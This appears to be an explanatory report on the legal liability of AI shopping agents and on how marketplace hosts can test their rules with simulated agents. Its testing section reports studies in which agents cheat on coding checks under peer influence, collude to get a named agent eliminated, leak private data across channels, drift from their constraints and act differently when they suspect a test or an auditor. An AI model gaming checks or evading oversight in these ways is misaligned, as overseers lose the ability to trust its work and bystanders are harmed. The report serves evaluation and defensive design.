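Amazon then filed a rewritten complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Perplexity asked the trial judge to dismiss the complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. The judge then threw out part of the complaint but let the claims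 about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published on 1 December. Amazon must still prove those claims.

### What hosts can still do

The August ruling doesn't oblige a host to admit anyone's agent. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. A host can also block agents technically, and it may still have a computer-access claim in other circumstances. The National Law Review suggests that a case could come out differently if the AI company's own servers connect to the host, if the company controls the passwords, or if its agent acts without a specific instruction or gets around a technical barrier.

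On 20 September, Amazon used its terms and a technical block against Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop on its site saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) points out that Amazon builds its own shopping tools and could lose sales and advertising revenue if agents shop elsewhere.

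This approach is limited because the terms bind the shopper and not Meta, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) observes. Amazon's remaining contract claim is against its own customers, whom it presumably doesn't want to sue. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries more broadly in comments on McCarthy's post that if every site writes its own restrictions, people could incur serious legal liability for not checking the terms of each site they visit.

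The marketplace's host is in a better position with its sellers, because the kettle shop accepted the terms itself. The host should put rules for agents in its terms for buyers too, because a buyer's shopping agent may come from a company that has no contract with the host.

The stranger whose server the kettle agent entered gains little from the ruling. If the agent runs on the shop's own computer, the court's reasoning suggests that her claim is against the shop, but she still has to prove that the shop intended the entry. A shop that only asked for a price comparison probably didn't. She should write to the shop at once, because the shop will find it harder to deny intent if it lets the agent continue after her letter. When a company runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face breach, it is easier to say who entered, but the victim still has to prove intent.

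### The excuse that the agent acted alone

Even if an agent is legally a tool, its owner might argue that it made its own decision. When Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline similarly argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for careless misinformation.

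A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault.

The AI Agent Accountability Act was a proposal when its backers announced it on 1 October 2026. A victim cannot sue under it unless it becomes law.

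### Three agents and one flood

AB 316 helps least when several companies can blame one another. Suppose the kettle shop needs to store 60 boxes overnight:

1. A storage broker's agent offers a covered yard. The last line of its message warns that the drain must stay clear.
2. The kettle shop's agent accepts, forwards the message to a courier firm's agent, and asks it to keep the driver's instructions to one line.
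3. The courier's agent writes one line and leaves out the drain.

The driver arrives in the dark and stacks the boxes over a drain he can't see. It rains, the flat next door floods, and Clara, who lives there, loses £6,000 worth of furniture.

Courts usually start by asking whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's act. Here all three agents were necessary for the loss, so that test doesn't single out one company. Clara therefore has to show that one of the companies was careless. The broker gave the warning, and the kettle shop passed it on in full. The courier looks most careless, but suppose it tested its software thoroughly and found that a missing warning would cause a £6,000 flood only once in 10,000 bookings.

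The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for carelessness in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Having a person check each booking would cost the courier £1. The expected harm is £6,000 / 10,000, or 60p, so by this test the courier was right not to check. The loss can't be attributed to any one company, because three contributed to it and none was at fault, so Clara pays for her own furniture. AB 316 doesn't change this, since nobody has argued that an AI acted autonomously.

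Even if one company was careless, Clara may be unable to prove it. The missing line shows up only if someone compares the broker's message with the courier's, which are in different companies' logs. A court can order the companies to hand them over, but the lawyers could easily cost more than £6,000. If nobody knew who ran the broker's agent, she would first need to have it traced. A host could require its sellers to keep their agents' messages for a year and release the relevant ones to anyone with a credible claim.

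Clara may also recover only part of her loss. Suppose a court finds the courier 60% to blame and the broker 40%, and the broker is bankrupt. English law would normally let her collect the whole £6,000 from the courier. In American states where each defendant pays only its own share, she would get £3,600.

### The European Union's answer

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with some of these problems. It applies to products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the courier's software was defective, Clara could claim from its developer without proving that anyone was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence. It could also presume a defect if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that a defect was likely.

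But she would have no claim under the directive against the courier if it merely used the software. A court might also decide that a program isn't defective if it fails once in 10,000 bookings. And the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work, so a flooded bakery would get nothing for its ovens. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help victims bring claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

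### Strict liability, insurance or negligence

Under strict liability, the courier would pay Clara even though it had taken reasonable care. Supporters argue that the courier profits from the agent and can improve it, while Clara can do neither. They also note that negligence law gives a careful company no reason to limit how much it uses a risky agent. Under negligence law, the courier will take a booking that earns it 30p and causes 60p of expected harm, because Clara and others like her bear that harm. Under strict liability, it would turn the booking down or charge more.

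Strict liability doesn't help victims if the courier has no money, so some supporters would also make insurance compulsory, as it is for cars in most countries. Insurers would pay victims and charge more for agents that cause more claims. In the example, the premium would be 60p per booking plus the insurer's costs.

Insurers would find this price hard to set because agents have a short record of losses. Many losses may also happen at once. Houses mostly burn down at different times, but a faulty update could make eighty firms' agents omit the same warning on the same night, at a cost of £480,000. An insurer would have to hold much more money in reserve, and small shops might not be able to afford the premium.

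The opposing argument is that negligence law has adapted to cars and computers and can adapt to agents. What counts as reasonable care can change as the technology improves, and careful companies don't have to pay for accidents they couldn't sensibly have prevented. Strict liability also wouldn't settle which of the three companies should pay Clara.

A comparison made at Harvard draws on the law about dogs and wolves. Under the traditional common law, a wolf's owner pays for the harm it does, however carefully he kept it, while a dog's owner pays only if he was careless or knew that this particular dog was dangerous. Many American states now have stricter rules for dog bites. Most AI agents seem more like dogs, since they are common, useful and usually harmless. On this view, owners should by default be liable only for negligence, but strictly liable for agents they know to be dangerous.

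The comparison with dogs is helpful, but an agent can have thousands of copies with the same model and instructions. If one copy breaks into a server, that reveals far more about the others than one dog's bite reveals about other dogs. Once a deployer knows of one such incident, the law should treat all the copies as known to be dangerous.

The case for strict liability is strongest for damage to property, leaks of private data and entry into other people's computers, because these harms are serious and bystanders can do little to prevent them. Compulsory insurance makes most sense for agents that can affect thousands of people, while negligence rules seem enough for an agent that sends an occasional mistaken email. Where several companies' agents contribute to a serious harm, the victim should be able to claim the full amount from any one of them. Victims like Clara have no chance to negotiate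 terms in advance, but the companies can agree in their contracts how to divide the cost.

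## Testing whether the rules work

Courts act after someone has been harmed, but a host can find many faults in its rules before the marketplace opens by running a copy of it with test agents. The host should keep measuring after the opening, because real sellers will do things the tests didn't include.

### What to measure

Suppose 10,000 interactions produce 300 harms to rivals and 20 to bystanders without the rules, and 100 and 60 with them. Total harm has halved, but harm to bystanders has tripled, perhaps because sellers that can no longer file false claims email strangers instead. The host should therefore count harms to rivals and bystanders separately. It also needs both totals and rates, because if the harm rate falls from 2% to 1% while interactions rise from 10,000 to 30,000, harms rise from 200 to 300.

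| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to rivals, and separately to bystanders | Harms per 1,000 interactions | Falls if agents move the harm to places the host can't see |
| Violations caught | Share of known violations that the host acted on | Covers only the kinds of violation the host knows about |
| False positives | Share of compliant agents that the host sanctioned | Can look small when most sanctions are wrong |
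| False reports | Share of reports that turn out to be untrue | A poor verifier also rejects true reports |
| Cost of checking | Money and staff time per violation stopped | Leaves out the time sellers spend on appeals |
| Compliant agents that stay | Share still trading after three months | Sellers with nowhere else to go stay under bad rules too |

The share of violations caught is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a list of the violations the host missed. In a test, the host can plant 50 violations and count how many it catches. After launch, it can compare random checks with customer complaints. If the checks find 30 violations and customers had already complained about 12 of them, customers report roughly 40% of the violations that such checks can find.

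A host that counts completed violations but not attempts can't distinguish agents that obey a rule from agents that a guard keeps stopping, like those in Abdullah X's confidential-file tests.

### Mixed populations

The test marketplace should mix compliant and hostile agents. The hostile share should be set at several levels, from 50%, the share of bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, down to the 2% that the host expects.

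Agents need to be tested together as well as alone, because they influence one another. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that no agent could complete honestly, because one of the five checks on the code contradicted the instructions. A scripted fourth member said it had cheated, said it had left the faulty check failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent. Agents cheated 62.9% of the time with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one.

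These averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. The two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, without ever reading its teammate's message. A host that tested only those three would conclude that agents don't affect one another, so a test of a new rule needs some agents that might either follow the rule or break it.

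### Rules on and rules off

To isolate a rule's effect, the host should run the same agents on the same tasks from the same starting point, with and without the rule. If the host introduces the opt-in norm in the same week that many sellers switch to a newer model, either change could cause a drop in unwanted messages. A rule usually has two parts, the text that agents read and the sanction or block that enforces it, so a full comparison has four versions: neither part, the text alone, the enforcement alone, and both.

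Stating a limit in the rules can lead some agents to request the full amount even when they need less. In a second experiment by X, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and requests above 30 units didn't count. When the agents' goal was the welfare of the whole group, two of 256 requests from agents that needed less than 30 units were for exactly 30 if they didn't know about the cap, compared with 16 if they did. Adding a line that told them to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero. Similarly, sellers that need only 20 stock checks an hour could make 60 because the host's rule allows it.

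Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, applied the on-off method to rules about who bears a loss when a group fails. Three agents running on the same model hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to contribute a target amount to a common fund. If the fund is still short after a round, a rule decides who is eliminated, and if it is short at the end, everyone left is eliminated. Chen compared five rules, changing only the sentence that stated the rule and its consequence, in 228 situations that combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 target amounts. With seven models, that came to 33,924 games.

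The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for four of the models:

| Who goes after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 9% | 21% |
| The agent that loses a vote | 18% | 76% | 8% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 15% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 22% | 58% |

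Changing only the rule moved the average by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a host can't assume that a rule tested on one model will suit another. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any situation, and a random draw did better on average for all seven models.

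Chen then looked at why the poorest agent did so badly, using GPT-5.1 in 17 of the situations. In one-round games, a poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the rules named the poorest as the loser. When Chen deleted that statement but kept the mechanics the same, the figure fell to 22%. The other agents had been holding back money so that the named agent would be eliminated. In three-round games without the statement, a poorest agent was still eliminated 65% of the time, because the agents worked out the rule by watching who was eliminated.

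If sellers in a marketplace share a delivery van and the smallest seller loses its slot whenever the van is overbooked, larger sellers have a reason to overbook. Hiding the rule would work only until they noticed the pattern. Choosing at random who loses a slot, or charging for overbooking, seems better, and the marketplace host can compare these options before launch.

Chen also compares each model with a simulated group that cooperates but makes occasional mistakes. Under the rule against the poorest, that group loses 4% of its members and Gemini 3 Pro loses 48%, which suggests that the losses come from how the agents play. But under the random rule the simulated group loses 79%, far more than any of the models, so the group is an odd standard of good conduct. The raw losses are easier to interpret. The game is also very simple, with three agents that cannot talk, and most of the models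 are well behind current ones, so a host should copy the method but not rely on the percentages.

### Agents rewarded for winning

Agents may follow a rule when they lose nothing by it but break it when following it would lose them a sale. X varied what agents stood to lose by lowering the payoff from using the firm's own specialist from 10 to 2, while the payoff from using the outside specialist, which the rule forbids, stayed at 10. With no rule in place, transfers to the outside specialist rose from 0% to 20.8% of runs, so a host that tested only equal payoffs would have concluded that it needed no rule.

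The marketplace's test should offer the same payment as a real violation would, such as £100 for messaging 10,000 strangers, and include instructions as blunt as those in Vending-Bench Arena. The host should also test several wordings of each task, because a single wording can make weak rules look better or worse than they are. When X gave agents three wordings of the same task with no rule in force, all three led to the same result on violations in only 63.5% of cases, compared with 95.8% under the detailed written rule.

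### Newcomers and returning offenders

The host should add new sellers halfway through the test and let hostile sellers buy new accounts at the real price. If a hostile seller has more money after 26 weeks than a compliant one with the same kettles, the rules haven't deterred it, even if the host removed it ten times.

The host should measure how long compliant newcomers take to make their first sale with and without the rules as well. If the rules lengthen that time from two days to three weeks, many newcomers will leave before they build up a reputation. The host should also suspend a few compliant test sellers, clear them on appeal, and measure how long their sales take to recover.

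Tests should place new agents in both a marketplace where other agents behave well and one where they behave badly. Among the agents that cheated in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, 13.7% of those with a cheating teammate justified it as normal practice, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. Some called cheating "the team norm", although only one teammate had mentioned it.

### Bystanders who never speak

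In the shared-repository tests by Choudhury and colleagues, the absent team never spoke, so the researchers used hidden checks to see whether its software still worked. They attributed a failure to a favour only if undoing the favour fixed it. They also wrote a matching version of each risky task in which the absent team had nothing at stake, to distinguish caution about harm from general reluctance to help.

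A marketplace host could create 500 simulated strangers, each with a consent record, an inbox and a few invented private facts. None would reply to messages. The host would then count the messages they receive and search for their private facts in listings, emails and other sellers' files. It could also create another 500 strangers with the same details and have them complain. If agents treat the second group better, the rules protect people mainly when they complain.

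### Constraint drift

An agent can have a rule in its instructions when it starts a task and act as if the rule had gone by the time it finishes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. They say that a rule still has force if it is available when the agent acts, is tied to the permission the agent is using, can be checked against what the action does, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision later. They describe five ways to lose this, which could all happen if the kettle agent shares its work with helper agents:

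- Memory: a summary turns "Ana withdrew her consent in May" into "Ana is a past customer".
- Authority: a helper that may read the customer list starts to edit it.
- Information flow: the agent pastes Ana's address into a message to another helper.
- Accountability: the log shows that a message went out but not which consent record the agent relied on.
- Pressure to succeed: the agent drops the consent check because it slows down sales.

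Li and colleagues measured the information-flow problem with 4,979 recorded runs from health care, finance, law and business. They replayed the recordings with a filter on the final answer only, and then with a filter on every channel:

| Filter | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory | Leaks anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
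| Final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Every channel | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

A tester who read only the final answers would think that the first filter had nearly solved the problem. The strictest filter tested stopped all forbidden leaks but also removed all the information that agents were allowed to give, so a host should measure both how much forbidden information leaks and how much permitted information gets through. Because the tests were replays, they can't show how live agents would respond to a filter, for instance by rewording what it removed.

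Before launch, the host runs the test agents itself and can record everything, including messages between helpers, stored notes, refused actions and the version of the rules in force. After launch, it sees only its own systems, but it can use the test to estimate how much harm it will miss. If the full test record contains 40 harms and only 25 would appear in the ordinary log, the true number after launch is likely to be at least 1.6 times the number logged, because real sellers have more places to hide harm than test agents do.

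### How many episodes are enough

Suppose the host runs 300 test episodes and finds no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so with 95% confidence the host can rule out only rates above 1%. At 10,000 episodes a week, a rate of 1% would mean 100 harms a week. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of harmless episodes:

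| Episodes with no harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms per week at 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

With a single harm in 300 episodes, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation counts only episodes in which the violation was possible. If just three of the 300 involved somebody who had withdrawn consent, the test can't rule out that agents ignore withdrawals 60% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Ten scenarios run 30 times each may give the host little more information than ten episodes would, and ten harmless episodes can't rule out a violation rate of 26%. Ozer and colleagues accounted for this dependence by treating each team as a unit when they calculated their margins of error, since teammates could read one another's posts.

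Comparing episodes with and without the rules takes fewer episodes when the rules have a large effect. If 300 episodes without the rules produce 12 harms and 300 with them produce three, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 4% of the time. That shows the rules help, but the remaining 1% harm rate could still be far too high if the harms are leaks of medical records.

### Why a good result can mislead

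Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, as some did in Vending-Bench Arena. Telling them they are being watched can also have unexpected effects. Ozer and colleagues told half their teams that a human auditor reviewed the team chat, where the agents were not supposed to discuss their tasks. In those teams, 6.3% of agents did so, compared with 3.2% in the others. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty check, and some were addressed to the team lead, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to inform. The monitored teams cheated slightly less, but the researchers had not set out to test that.

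A host can remove obvious signs of a test, such as round numbers and customers called Test User, but it will never know whether it has removed them all. A better check is to put a few dozen invented strangers into the live marketplace. If sellers break the opt-in norm with 3% of these strangers but broke it with only 1% in the test, the host should rely on the 3% figure.

Simulated people can complain too much or too little. A simulated stranger told to report unwanted messages will probably report every one. Most real people just delete them, so the host would expect too much from its complaints form. Without such instructions, simulated people seem to complain too little. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. When the service agent made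 a mistake, the simulated customers tended to try something else where people would have objected. They also gave higher ratings than people did, and the agent succeeded more often with them.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A host should have real people, including speakers of several dialects, repeat a sample of the tests, and correct its simulated complaint figures if theirs differ.

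### Signs of failure after launch

One warning sign is that reports rise while confirmed violations do not. If 200 reports a week led to 60 confirmed violations in March, and 600 a week lead to 60 in June, sellers may be using reports against their rivals, or they may be reporting a new trick that the verifier doesn't recognise. A person can tell which by rechecking 50 of the rejected reports.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
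|---|---|---|
| Violations fall just after the host cuts checking | The host is finding less, not preventing more | Random checks at the old rate |
| Outsiders complain about things missing from the log | Agents have moved to email or other sites | Messages to the invented strangers |
| New accounts appear soon after removals | Offenders are coming back | Payment details and listing text |
| Sanctions fall mostly on small or new sellers | A rule or verifier singles them out | On-off comparison by size of seller |
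| Many sellers stop just below a limit | They treat the limit as an allowance | The total that each recipient receives |
| More appeals succeed | The verifier has got worse or the rules are unclear | A sample of sanctions that nobody appealed |
| Compliant sellers leave | Wrongful sanctions or high costs | Interviews with those who left |

Chen recommends repeating the tests after any change to the models, their instructions, the resources or the rules. But a host can't rerun every test each time one of 1,000 sellers updates its agent. It could run a standard set of 300 episodes after ordinary updates and the full series only for new rules and widely used new models.

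### A checklist for an outside auditor

Chen suggests presenting the results as a safety case. This names the hazard, sets out the evidence that the rules control it, and lists what would undermine that evidence, such as hidden communication between agents. An auditor should be able to do the following without relying on the host's summary:

1. Confirm that the live marketplace uses the same rules and checking software as the tests, and that the tests covered the models most sellers use.
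2. Rerun one on-off comparison with tasks that the host has never seen.
3. Find separate figures for harm to rivals and to bystanders, with the number of episodes in which each harm was possible.
4. Work out the highest rate of harm that the results still allow.
5. Plant 50 violations through test accounts and count how many the host catches.
6. Judge 50 random sanctions and 50 rejected reports again without seeing the host's reasons.
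7. Reconstruct one sanction from the first report to the appeal, using only the stored records.
8. Speak to compliant sellers who left and to people without accounts who received messages.
9. Compare the date of the last full test with the dates of later changes to the rules and to the most common models.
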